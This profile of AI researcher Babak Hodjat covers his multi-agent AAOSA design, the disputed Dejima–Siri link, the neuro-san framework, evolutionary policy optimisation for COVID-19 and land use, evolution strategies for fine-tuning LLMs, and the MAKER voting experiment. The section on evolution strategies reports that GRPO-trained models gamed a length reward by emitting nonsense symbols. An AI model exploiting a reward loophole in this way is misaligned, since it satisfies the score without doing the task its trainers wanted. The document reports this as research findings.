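# Babak Hodjat on AI agents, multi-agent systems and their risks

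## Hodjat's career and his idea of an agent

Babak Hodjat is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who leads AI research at Cognizant, an IT services and consulting company. Since the 1990s he has worked on multi-agent systems, in which several programs with separate responsibilities exchange messages to complete work together. He argues that organisations should build many narrow, connected agents rather than hand everything to one all-purpose model. He also holds that people must approve the riskier decisions and answer for the results. His laboratory now offers free software for building such networks, which follows a design that he and two colleagues described in 1998.

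According to an interview in Kyushu University's *Developer of the Natural Language Interface behind Apple’s Siri* (2024), Hodjat came to the university in Fukuoka, Japan, in April 1997 to work with Makoto Amamiya, a specialist in distributed AI. He earned his doctorate in AI there and, with friends from the university, founded Dejima, which made natural-language interfaces, in what he recalls as 1997 or 1998. He later led mobile engineering at Sybase iAnywhere, a business software firm. In 2007 and 2008 he and his partners set up Genetic Finance, which became Sentient Technologies and traded stocks using evolutionary computation (repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones). He has worked at Cognizant since 2019. Reuters' *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says* (2026) and Cognizant's *Our experts* both give his title as chief AI officer, though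 one of his company biographies lists an older title, chief technology officer for AI.

### Why agents then, and why agents now

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and reason in language. Hodjat now uses "agent" to mean an LLM plus code that lets it choose and use tools to carry out a task with some autonomy. In his example, a bare model given a coding task writes some code and stops, while an agent can run the code, look at the result and try again.

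The word "agent" meant something different when Hodjat started out. In *Babak Hodjat on building smarter, more helpful AI*, a Dropbox podcast interview, he recalls that AI researchers of the late 1980s and 1990s had found the all-intelligent machine too big a problem. They turned instead to programs that might handle a small, simplified piece of the world, and called them agents. Hodjat wanted to know whether many of these "idiot savant" agents could solve larger problems together.

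Today he uses agents for the opposite reason. A single LLM can play an expert in almost any field, an ordinary user or a hacker, and it behaves differently in each role. A business that wants it to do one job has to rule out the others. In Tech Brew's *Siri pioneer says AI push could help Apple’s digital assistant catch up* (2024), he describes telling the model what to do, how to do it and which tools to use, and to do nothing else. He calls the result a knowledge worker in a box.

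Both arguments lead to the same design of connected agents, but the limits on those agents are not equally firm. A volume-control agent from the 1990s kept to its job because it had no other abilities. An LLM agent keeps to its job because it is instructed to, and the underlying model can still do everything it could do before. Its tools limit it more firmly. An agent with no tool for issuing payments cannot issue one itself, whatever text it produces, although it may be able to send a request to another agent that can. A modern agent's narrowness therefore depends more on what its builder has connected to it than on the description of its role.

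### How AAOSA divides up a command

*An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture* (Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya, 1998) describes Hodjat's design from the earlier period, known as AAOSA. Each agent has three parts. A process unit does the agent's job, such as enlarging a map, and the designer may write it in any way. A communications unit receives requests and determines whether the agent can handle them or should forward them. It uses an interpretation policy, in the simplest case a table of key words, and an address book of other agents. A rewards unit receives feedback on earlier decisions, keeps the agent's share and passes the rest back to the agents that sent the request.

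Each agent compares the request with the few patterns relevant to its job, and no central program interprets the whole request. The agent then rates its confidence in the closest match. If that confidence is below a set threshold, it forwards the request to an agent that looks more suitable.

In *Adaptive Interaction Using the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA)*, Hodjat and Amamiya follow one command through a small network of agents. The application is a travel map that accepts typed text and pointing. An input regulator sits at the top, with an information agent and a map-view agent below it. The information agent has agents under it for things like hotels and restaurants, and the map-view agent has one for magnification and one for shifting the map. The user types "move it closer", which could mean zooming in or shifting the map.

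1. The input regulator sends the phrase to the information agent and the map-view agent with the message "Is this yours?" Both put the same question to the agents below them.
2. Every agent on the information side answers "Not mine", so the information agent answers "Not mine" as well.
3. The magnification agent and the shifting agent both answer "It is mine". The map-view agent now has two claims to one request, which Hodjat and Amamiya call a contradiction, and it reports "Maybe mine" to the input regulator.
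4. The input regulator has no claim from an agent of higher priority, so it tells the map-view agent to resolve the contradiction.
5. The map-view agent asks the user whether she means magnification or shifting. She picks magnification. The agent stores the answer, forwards the phrase to the magnification agent with the message "This is yours", and the map zooms in.

A contradiction also arises when an agent receives the message "This is yours" but neither it nor any agent below it can interpret the request, or when the user shows that the result was wrong. In each case, the aim is to find the one agent where the interpretation failed and correct the failure there. The user only has to answer a question about the point in doubt, and the other agents do not need to learn anything.

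The design has limits that its inventors admit. In its simplest form the learning is memorisation, so "move it closer" will keep meaning magnification, whatever the user was just doing. Much also depends on how well the designers divide up the work at the start. In the paper with Savoie, the agent chooses at random when no match is reliable, then waits for feedback. This is a reasonable way to learn on a map, where a wrong guess wastes a second or two, but it would be a bad way to run a payroll.

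Hodjat told Dropbox that Dejima's founders first had home entertainment in mind and wanted to program a video recorder by talking to it. He remembers an early demonstration with a television, a DVD player and a satellite receiver with 500 channels. The adviser he put in front of the microphone sat silent for a minute or two, then explained that he did not usually talk to his TV. *Multi-Agent-Based Adaptive AV Interface*, by El-Basuny and Amamiya, describes a system of this kind, in which a community of agents replaces the remote control.

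Suppose a living-room agent has a television agent and a video-recorder agent below it, and the owner buys a DVD player. Under the 1998 rules, the new DVD agent can join while the system is running. It gets a unique address from a name server and registers with the living-room agent, which enters it in the address book. It then advertises its responsibilities, such as discs and the commands "play" and "pause". Nobody has to rewrite the television or recorder agents. The command "channel five" still works because the DVD agent responds that it isn't responsible for it.

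Yesterday only the recorder agent claimed "Play the film", but today the DVD agent claims it too, so the living-room agent has to ask which machine the owner means. The result is worse if the living-room agent has already learned that "play" belongs to the recorder. It may then send the command straight there, and the DVD agent cannot claim it until the owner complains.

In *Iterative Statistical Language Model Generation*, a joint paper by Dejima and the Californian research institute SRI International, Hodjat, Franco and colleagues write that a new agent has a "minimal disruptive effect" on the old ones. The old agents' code stays the same, but words they share with the new agent become ambiguous. SRI's website dates the paper to 2021, but the paper's newest reference is from 2002. The paper also reports a test in which ten people each made 75 spoken requests about S&P 500 companies from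 set scenarios and 25 of their own. AAOSA completed 92% of the tasks, even though the speech recogniser had an error rate of 13.2% at the setting where missed keywords and false detections were equally common. Hodjat and colleagues credit the agent network with recovering 50 to 70% of the utterances that contained misheard words. They did not run a conventional language parser on the same requests, so the test shows that AAOSA could work in a narrow domain, but not whether it worked better than the alternatives.

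### How much of Siri was Dejima's work?

Hodjat's best-known credential is Siri, the voice assistant that Apple released on the iPhone in 2011. His connection to it is partly documented. In July 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, awarded SRI $22 million for the first phase of CALO, a project to build a software assistant that learns from its user. DARPA (2003) listed Dejima as one of the 20 subcontractors. SRI International's *Artificial intelligence* traces Siri to this work and dates its spin-out as a company to 2007. The joint paper on spoken requests also shows that SRI's speech researchers had first-hand knowledge of AAOSA.

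The rest comes from Hodjat, who told Dropbox that he was "not officially part of Siri", but that Dejima's vice-president of engineering, its architects and many of its other staff ended up working on Siri and adopted Dejima's core language technique. He went further when he told Kyushu University that the original Siri used AAOSA as its language-understanding component. Cognizant's *Babak Hodjat* calls Dejima's invention "the technology behind Apple's Siri", but in another biography Cognizant says only that it "helped form the foundation".

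Dejima is largely absent from the history of Siri told by its founders, Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber. In *Secrets of Siri*, an article for the Computer History Museum based partly on a long-unpublished interview with the three, Weber credits decades of research by Cheyer, Siri's chief scientist Didier Guzzoni, David Martin, Luc Julia and others, at SRI and elsewhere. Weber singles out Active Ontologies, a framework in which the Siri team built and coordinated its AI modules, but mentions neither Dejima nor Hodjat. On the podcast Pioneers of AI, Cheyer starts the history in 1993, before Hodjat had reached Kyushu.

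SRI International's own account, *How agents took computing to a new era*, traces a line from its Open Agent Architecture (OAA) through CALO to Siri. Hodjat defined his own design, AAOSA, in contrast to OAA. The travel map in the 1998 papers reworks one that Cheyer and Julia had built with OAA. In OAA, agents communicate through facilitators, coordinating programs that keep track of what the agents under them can do, and a separate agent handled the map's language processing. AAOSA spreads both the coordination and the language processing across the network.

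The two accounts can both be true. An assistant could coordinate its components using SRI's approach and still use Dejima's technique inside the component that handles language. Hodjat says that his technique started from an ontology, a map of the concepts in the domain being discussed, and the name Active Ontologies suggests a similar starting point. But the resemblance could come from borrowing or from two groups working on the same problem at the same time. Press coverage from the period does not settle the question either. Red Herring's *The invisible secretary* (2003) credited CALO's language algorithms to "the SRI team", which may or may not have included SRI's subcontractors.

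According to the documents, Dejima was one of 20 subcontractors on the project from which Siri came. Dejima staff plausibly moved to Siri, which would be easy to check if Hodjat named them. Hodjat is the only source for the claim that AAOSA ran inside early versions of Siri. His statement that "my team started Siri" looks too strong, because Cheyer came from SRI, and Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) describes Kittlaus as a former executive of the Norwegian phone company Telenor Mobile. Cheyer could probably settle the question. He later became Hodjat's business partner, and Computer History Museum's *Adam Cheyer* lists him as a co-founder of Sentient.

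### AAOSA as a prompt

In December 2024 Hodjat revived AAOSA for language models in *Getting started with AI agents (part 1)*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat (Hodjat, 2024). The article provides a system prompt, meaning standing instructions for a model, that turns an LLM into an AAOSA agent. When an inquiry arrives, the agent finds out which agents below it are responsible for all or part of the inquiry and asks what they need. Once it has gathered the requirements, it delegates the inquiry to them and compiles their answers into a single response. It must also be ready for an agent above to call it in the same way.

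The model treats the agents below it as tools. In Hodjat's article, each call contains the inquiry in plain language and a "mode". Depending on the mode, the agent says whether the inquiry belongs to it, lists what it would need, or responds. The first and last modes match the 1998 messages "Is this yours?" and "This is yours". The request for requirements has no 1998 counterpart.

LLM agents no longer need some of the old machinery. An LLM can judge whether a request concerns payroll without a crude table of key words, and agents can write to each other in English instead of the elaborate special languages their predecessors needed. But the rewards unit is gone too. The sample prompt contains nothing that makes an agent remember a correction, and no instructions for when two agents claim the same piece of work. A language model may well handle such a clash sensibly, but the 1998 agent was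 required to report it.

Hodjat advises builders to start from workflows rather than the organisation chart, because people work with different colleagues on different tasks. He also wants the network to be a directed acyclic graph, in which no agent is both above and below another, directly or through intermediaries. This makes requests much less likely to loop between agents.

His main example is an employee who tells the search box on the company intranet that their partner has died. The message is relevant to the legal agent and the human resources (HR) agent, which has benefits and payroll agents below it. If the employee adds that they need next week off, the search-box agent asks which agents the inquiry belongs to. HR consults the agents below it, payroll claims the question of leave pay, and HR replies that part of the inquiry belongs to it. An IT agent declines the inquiry.

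The payroll agent then reports its requirements, which are the exact dates and the company's rule on paid bereavement leave. It cannot call the HR agent to get the rule, because HR is above it and the graph allows no loops. Instead, it returns both requirements to HR, which supplies the rule from the policy documents. HR cannot supply the dates, since "next week" might mean five days or seven, so it passes that requirement up to the search-box agent, which asks the employee. Once HR has the dates and the rule, it delegates the work. Payroll calculates the pay, and benefits checks the effect on health insurance. The search-box agent merges everything into one reply, so the employee doesn't need to know that one department grants the leave and another pays for it.

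### neuro-san

Hodjat's laboratory has turned this scheme into neuro-san, an open-source framework for building and running networks of LLM agents. According to Cognizant's *Build Multi-Agent Systems In Minutes*, a developer defines the network in a configuration file written in HOCON, a readable format, without having to program its structure in Python. Each agent can use a different LLM. A tool called the Agent Network Designer drafts a network from a plain-language description. The agents use AAOSA to route requests without a central controller. Cognizant also sells the Neuro AI Multi-Agent Accelerator, which is built on the framework.

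The treatment of private data is new. Anything in an LLM's prompt goes to the model, and often to the outside company that runs it. Cognizant's *Neuro SAN* (2025) warns that sensitive information can leak this way as agents pass work to one another. So neuro-san has a second channel, called sly_data, for named values that accompany the conversation but stay out of the prompts. The project's documentation, *NeuroAI data-driven System for multi-Agent Networks*, gives the example of a login name that the user's program sends alongside a chat message.

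In the leave example, a developer could pass the employee's staff number through this channel. The payroll model would call its tool for the pay record without receiving the number, and ordinary code inside the tool would read the number and query the database. Developers decide which values each agent may share and which may cross into another network. Cognizant (2026) also lists explicit authorisation, checks on the data's structure, and audit records among the controls. These measures protect only the data that developers route through the channel. If the employee types a salary into the chat, or the payroll tool returns it as text for the model to put into a sentence, the model receives the salary.

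Cognizant runs its own intranet on neuro-san. The company reports that more than 250 agents serve 350,000 employees and have carried out over 10 million actions, and that support tickets have fallen by half. It does not give the period for that fall or say what else changed, so the numbers are better evidence of scale than of benefit. In a more candid article on scaling such systems, Cognizant says that when agent networks use real tools and data, an agent may route a task in a way that nobody intended. Nothing is obviously broken, but the network is "no longer something you can fully reason about".

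## Evolved decision strategies and AI for good

Hodjat's other long-running interest is evolutionary computation, which he took up at Sentient and has continued at Cognizant. An evolutionary program starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random, and scores each one on the task. It drops the weak candidates, combines parts of the strong ones, makes small random changes to the offspring and scores the new generation. Nobody has to know in advance what a good solution looks like, as long as candidates can be scored.

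### Sentient's trading fund

A long search may score millions of candidates, but many machines can share the work. *Accelerating Evolution Through Gene Masking and Distributed Search* (2023) describes a simple arrangement in which a central machine, the hub, stores only the best candidate so far. The other machines run their own evolution and contact the hub regularly to report a better candidate or collect one. Sentient kept most details of its own system secret, so it may have worked differently.

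According to ICTbusiness' *Silicon Valley Hedge Fund Takes On Wall Street With AI Trader*, Sentient spent nearly a decade training a system to search billions of pieces of data, spot trends and trade stocks. Many hedge funds used AI only to suggest ideas, but Sentient's software traded by itself. According to XBRL's *The Machines Are Trading Now* (2017), the fund was trading only its own money in February of that year. It had a red button for emergencies and had published no results. One former employee recalled with surprise that the system had traded profitably through an unprecedented downgrade of US debt, although the historical data contained nothing like it. That is encouraging, but reports of profitable trades are of little use as evidence without a record of the fund's losses.

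Claims that Sentient ran the world's largest distributed AI system come from promotional material. *Sentient Technologies*, a company profile on the recruitment site Hired, claims "the largest compute grid dedicated to AI" and the largest implementation of evolutionary algorithms. Sentient didn't disclose its returns and revealed little about its technology, so outsiders couldn't check these claims or its trading results. Hodjat's later work on evolution, at Cognizant, is much easier to examine.

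### A predictor and a prescriptor

A trader can test a strategy on old prices, but most decisions can't be tested this way. A hospital, for example, cannot try a thousand treatment policies on its patients to see which scores best. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for such cases, known as ESP. The team included Hodjat and Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and Cognizant. ESP was already part of LEAF, Cognizant's platform for evolutionary AI.

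The method needs records of past decisions, each with a context, the actions someone took and the outcomes. In medicine these might be a patient's description, the drugs, and the resulting health, side effects and cost. ESP then works in a loop:

1. Ordinary machine learning produces a predictor, a model that takes a context and some actions and estimates the outcomes.
2. Evolution produces a prescriptor, a second model that takes a context and proposes actions. The records do not show which actions would have been best, so the prescriptor has no correct answers to copy. Instead, each candidate proposes actions, the predictor estimates the results, and the candidates with the best estimates survive.
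3. The user tries the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. The new results join the records, and the loop starts again.

Francon and colleagues tested ESP on three small problems. In the first, the best action followed a wave-like curve as the context changed. ESP found the pattern within 50 trials and matched it almost exactly within 125. Neither direct evolution, which uses no predictor, nor PPO had done as well after 3,000 trials. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning (RL) method, which means it adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns reward. The second problem was balancing a pole on a moving cart, which ESP learned faster and more consistently than direct evolution and two RL methods.

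The third was Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. ESP mastered the course in about 80,000 games, while direct evolution never did, although it ran roughly ten times as long. Francon and colleagues think the predictor helped because it was slightly inaccurate. In the real game a single flap can decide the outcome, and the predictor smoothed out these abrupt changes, which made good strategies easier to find.

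### Infections against restrictions

In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), again including Hodjat, applied ESP to COVID-19. The context was the growth of cases in a country over the previous 21 days. The actions were eight kinds of restriction, from school closures to border controls, each with a strictness level from 0 up to 2, 3 or 4. The outcomes to keep low were the number of new cases and the sum of the strictness levels, which stood in for economic cost.

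With two goals there is usually no single best plan. Suppose plan A scores 10 for strictness and leads to 500 predicted cases a day, while plan B scores 12 and leads to 600. Plan A is better on both goals, so nobody should choose B. Plan C scores 6 and leads to 900 cases, but it remains an option because some governments might accept more infections for fewer restrictions. The plans that no other plan beats on both goals form the Pareto front, and a person chooses among them.

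For Italy on 18 May 2020, the prescriptor at one end of the front kept every restriction at its maximum, and predicted cases fell quickly. The prescriptor at the other end lifted all restrictions, and predicted cases surged. One in the middle kept schools and workplaces closed but lifted most other restrictions, and predicted cases still fell, though a little more slowly. If workplaces also opened, cases could rise again.

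Miikkulainen and colleagues concluded that schools and workplaces matter most, because people there spend a long time indoors together. But the scoring may have contributed to this result. Closing the borders completely added four points to a plan's score, while closing all but essential workplaces added three. Those points are unlikely to reflect the relative economic costs of the two measures, and a search for low scores will favour any effective measure whose score understates its cost.

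The forecasts were also rough. In a test on 20 countries, the predictor's case totals for the next two weeks were off by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the best of four standard methods. Evolution, however, used the predictor to judge plans lasting 180 days. For Italy in mid-March 2020, the model's forecast of cases under lockdown was well below the actual number. Miikkulainen and colleagues called the system a proof of concept and said it was not yet used in real decision making.

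### When the predictor is wrong

The main objection to ESP is that a plan can score well either because it works or because the predictor overrates it. Evolution cannot separate the two cases, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find overrated plans.

Francon and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can create "false optima" that mislead the search. The third step of the loop addresses this. A prescriptor that exploits a predictor's error will perform worse than predicted when someone tries it, and the next predictor can learn from the result. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024) adds that prescriptors are evaluated against a series of predictors as the loop repeats, so exploiting an error in one may not work with the next.

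This is a good answer for Flappy Bird, where a crash does no harm, but a much weaker one for a pandemic, because no government can run a few hundred trial lockdowns. The predictor can still learn from whatever governments do, but they will rarely try the unusual plans it has the least data on. Letting a person choose helps only partly, since the forecast for each option comes from the same predictor. Confidence ranges give some warning, and in the COVID-19 study they were often widest for plans that lifted most restrictions.

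### The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge

The COVID-19 study led to the Pandemic Response Challenge, held in 2020 and 2021 by XPRIZE, an organisation that runs contests for large cash prizes. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 teams from 23 countries took part, with members including epidemiologists, public health experts and data scientists. The teams first submitted predictors for 235 countries and regions, then prescriptors that scheduled 12 kinds of measure, including masks and contact tracing. A region could not follow several teams' advice at once, so the organisers scored the plans with a predictor. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver's team was one of the winners, and *Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021) cites her paper on winning the "500k"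 challenge.

Meyerson and colleagues, including Hodjat, later tried to evolve better prescriptors from the entries. The 169 prescriptors worked in very different ways, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate each one. They put these copies into a population of 200 and ran ESP for 100 generations. The evolved prescriptors beat about 75% of the trade-offs on the copies' Pareto front. The researchers estimated that a decision-maker with a fixed limit on strictness would almost always have preferred an evolved plan. Some entries that had scored poorly on their own contributed a good deal to the final front.

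The evolved plans were optimized for 100 generations against the same predictor that scored the results, which makes their win over the human entries hard to interpret. The comparison with evolution from random networks is fairer, because those networks were optimized in the same way and still did worse. It is good evidence that the experts' ideas gave the search a better start, but not that the final plans would have prevented infections.

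There is less evidence of use by governments. Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) write in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* that results from the challenge helped to inform decision-makers during the 2021 surge in Valencia, Spain, and before schools opened in Iceland that autumn. This account is not independent, because Hodjat and other Cognizant researchers co-wrote the paper. It also does not establish which recommendations officials followed or what effect they had.

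### Project Resilience

The competition became the model for Project Resilience, a non-profit effort that volunteers started in 2022. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, hosts it. The plan was to build a public service where outside experts could submit predictors and prescriptors for problems in areas such as health and the environment, and decision-makers could compare and use these models.

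The first application was land use. Young and colleagues divided the world's land into a grid and asked how each cell could store more carbon with as little change as possible. A prescriptor could turn cropland into forest, for example, but could not change cities or land that people had never disturbed. One evolved prescriptor changed 19.7% of the land on average and removed 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The better of two simple rules changed 19.8% and removed 14 tonnes per hectare.

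In individual cells, however, the evolved prescriptor did better on both counts in only one of 24,204 cases. It did better on average by making a few very large changes where they would do the most good. This strategy is clever, but would be less welcome to farmers in those places. The evolved plans also took most of their new forest from cropland. The researchers therefore added a third goal, limiting crop loss, and still found plans that beat the simple rule on all three counts.

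The results also depend heavily on the predictor. On unseen data from around the world, a method called a random forest made slightly smaller errors than a neural network. But it predicted that very large changes would have little effect. Such changes were rare in the data, but evolving prescriptors often proposed them, so Young and colleagues chose the neural network. Its predictions broadly matched a carbon simulation on which of these changes would release carbon and which would absorb it, but this only loosely checks the amounts. The carbon figures used for training came from the same simulation, so the gains are also simulated.

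A group from Project Resilience used ESP to control chlorine levels in water networks in its 2025 competition entry, *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), the researchers continued this work and retrained the predictor on new data from the best agents, much as Francon and colleagues had recommended. The research appears to be active, but it is unclear whether the public service itself is running in 2026 or whether any government relies on it.

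### Evolving language models

Hodjat's laboratory has also applied evolution to LLMs. Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, meaning that they train it further for particular tasks, and they often use RL to do it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, with Hodjat and Miikkulainen among them, used evolution strategies (ES) instead. They made 30 copies of a model, added small random changes to all of each copy's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and scored the copies on the task. Then they moved the original model towards the changes that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. In symbols, the new parameters are

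θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ stands for the old parameters, α for the step size, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the random change to copy n, and Zₙ for how far that copy's score was above or below average. ES never has to trace errors back through the model, as RL does, and this saves a lot of memory. Researchers had assumed that random changes to billions of parameters would be hopelessly inefficient.

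On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by simple arithmetic, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, another widely used RL method. In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the length of its answers, with the highest reward for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited a loophole by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. A small penalty for straying from the original model did not prevent this, but larger ones did. This did not happen in any ES run, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES favours solutions whose near neighbours also score well, and the near neighbours of a loophole often do not.

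Other groups soon repeated the comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight tests, usually by a few points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found ES slightly ahead on all four of their tasks when it ran for long enough. All three groups tested Countdown:

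| Study | Model | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the Llama model, ES did about equally well in both laboratories, while GRPO did more than twice as well in the second as in the first. Much of ES's original lead may therefore have come from a weak GRPO result, although Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model. ES is a serious competitor to RL, but the later tests do not support the claim that it is generally better.

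Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that with equal computing power, GRPO improved a model's first answer more, but ES made it more likely that at least one of 16 or 32 answers would be right. ES's advantage is useful where a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics. Other researchers are reducing the computing resources the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a version with simpler random changes, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, improved on it in 11 of 14 tests, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

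The main worry about ES is that it makes models forget other abilities. When Abdi and colleagues used it to train a model on Countdown, the model's score on an older test of common sense fell by about 10%, even after it had stopped improving at Countdown. GRPO caused no such decline. When Hoy and colleagues taught a model four tasks in a row, ES cut its score on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. But ES preserved the model's ability to follow instructions better than GRPO did. Ba and colleagues blame the forgetting on training for too long on too few examples, and found that models kept most of their other abilities under better settings. Even if they are wrong, forgetting would matter less for an agent with one narrow job than for a general-purpose model.

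## One large model or many small agents

Hodjat thinks companies should build narrow agents now instead of waiting for one AI that does everything. In HFS's *Meet Babak, one of agentic’s original inventors*, an interviewer from the analyst firm called such an AI the "god model", and Hodjat described the idea as "technically limited and socially unworkable". His full argument draws on this interview, his conversation with Dropbox and a paper he co-wrote:

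1. LLMs are pre-trained. Their picture of the world is fixed when training ends, and they do not learn as they go.
2. Plugins and prompts can make up for this only so far. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with Hodjat among them, add that a model becomes less reliable as the text it has to keep in view gets longer. A single agent with instructions for every department has a lot to keep in view.
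3. A narrow agent needs only the information for its own job, and developers can test, update or replace it without touching the others.
4. Companies should therefore build networks of narrow agents. If they hold out for the god model, Hodjat told HFS, "You'll wait 10 years" for something that may never be stable or usable.

The point about pre-training is correct, but it hardly favours many agents over one. Every agent in a neuro-san network also runs on a pre-trained LLM, and dividing the work among 20 of them doesn't add to their training. Hodjat's remedy is to give models tools to look things up instead of relying on their training, but a single agent can use such tools too. The case for many agents therefore depends on whether one agent handles a large, varied job badly, and whether a network is easier to check.

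Companies can also use both. A better general model makes a better payroll agent. Hodjat advises companies not to tie themselves to one vendor's models, which leaves them free to switch to a stronger one.

Hodjat thinks more general intelligence is possible. He told Dropbox that AI is "a few major breakthroughs away" from systems that learn as they go, and that the human brain proves such learning can exist. A person can change their picture of the world after one counterexample, while an LLM has to process huge amounts of data repeatedly before release. He thinks later fine-tuning mostly makes the LLM prefer some of its existing behaviours over others. He regards LLMs as proof that scaling up can produce unexpected abilities, but suspects that other methods, including evolution, could do so more efficiently. He therefore complains that the field is "myopically focused on one architecture".

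Hodjat told HFS that AI had moved from "aspirational" attempts to build one model for everything to engineered systems with defined jobs and limits. He thinks it is useful for OpenAI and DeepMind to pursue an all-purpose model, but he doesn't want businesses to plan around one.

In February 2026, Hodjat told Reuters that fears for the IT services industry, raised by new tools from Anthropic and other companies, were "overblown". According to TRT World's *AI threat to large IT firms overblown, tech firm Cognizant says*, he said that businesses were far from being able to rely on a single, all-purpose agent and that most still needed help with engineering, integrating and governing AI. "That mapping is our job," he said. Cognizant, his employer, sells this work and would probably sell less of it if a general agent worked without such help. He may still be right, but his employer's interest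 is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his word. His laboratory has supplied some through an experiment that others can repeat.

### How MAKER works

MAKER makes agents as narrow as possible by giving each one a single step. Meyerson and colleagues tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

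For each move, MAKER works as follows:

1. An agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position.
2. Other agents attempt the same step without seeing its answer. MAKER accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. If k is 3, three matching replies settle the matter at once, but after one wrong reply the right answer needs four votes.
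3. MAKER discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again. Such replies often come from a model that has become confused, so repairing the format would let bad answers into the vote.
4. The new position goes to the agents responsible for the next move.

The mathematics comes from an old gambling problem. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote on a step with probability 1 / [1 + ((1−p)/p)^k]. The task succeeds only if all s steps do, so the chance of finishing without an error is

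P(success) = [1 + ((1−p)/p)^k]^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | 99% accuracy per reply | 99.9% accuracy per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

Small increases in k, the lead in votes an answer needs to win, greatly reduce errors because a wrong answer must be chosen several times on the same step to win. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only a little more than ten times as much. But if each agent handles many steps, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because a long answer is right only if every part is right, and correct votes become rare.

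### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on a sample of moves. Small models without special training in reasoning made about as few errors per step as more advanced ones and cost much less. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and set k to 3. MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using at least three replies for each.

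One move, step 10,241, needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published sample replies, the losing agents read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, so they treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 there. Two groups of agents made this same illegal move but wrote down the new position differently, so MAKER counted their answers as separate candidates, which split the wrong votes. The right answer kept pulling ahead when the researchers drew more samples, but the step shows that several agents can make the same mistake.

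The agents also had a lot of help, because their prompt contained the whole strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, they were to move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, they were to make the only legal move that left it alone. No agent had to plan anything, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) acknowledges that MAKER focuses on "flawless execution of a known plan". Few office procedures come as a list of tiny steps with one right answer each, and ordinary software can often handle those that do. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program can solve Towers of Hanoi too, but they wanted to measure how far LLMs could get without tools.

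In a second experiment, agents had to multiply two numbers without a ready-made plan. Some proposed ways to split up the problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what a single agent managed. This is an encouraging start, but multiplication is unusually easy to split up and its answers are easy to compare, unlike a task such as reorganising a company's supply chain.

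### When agents make the same mistake

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one reply does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. Early tests supported this. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the researchers tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies removed some of the correlated errors.

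Voting makes an error more likely if a model usually gives the same wrong answer at a step. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree. By the same formula, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% of the time at k = 10.

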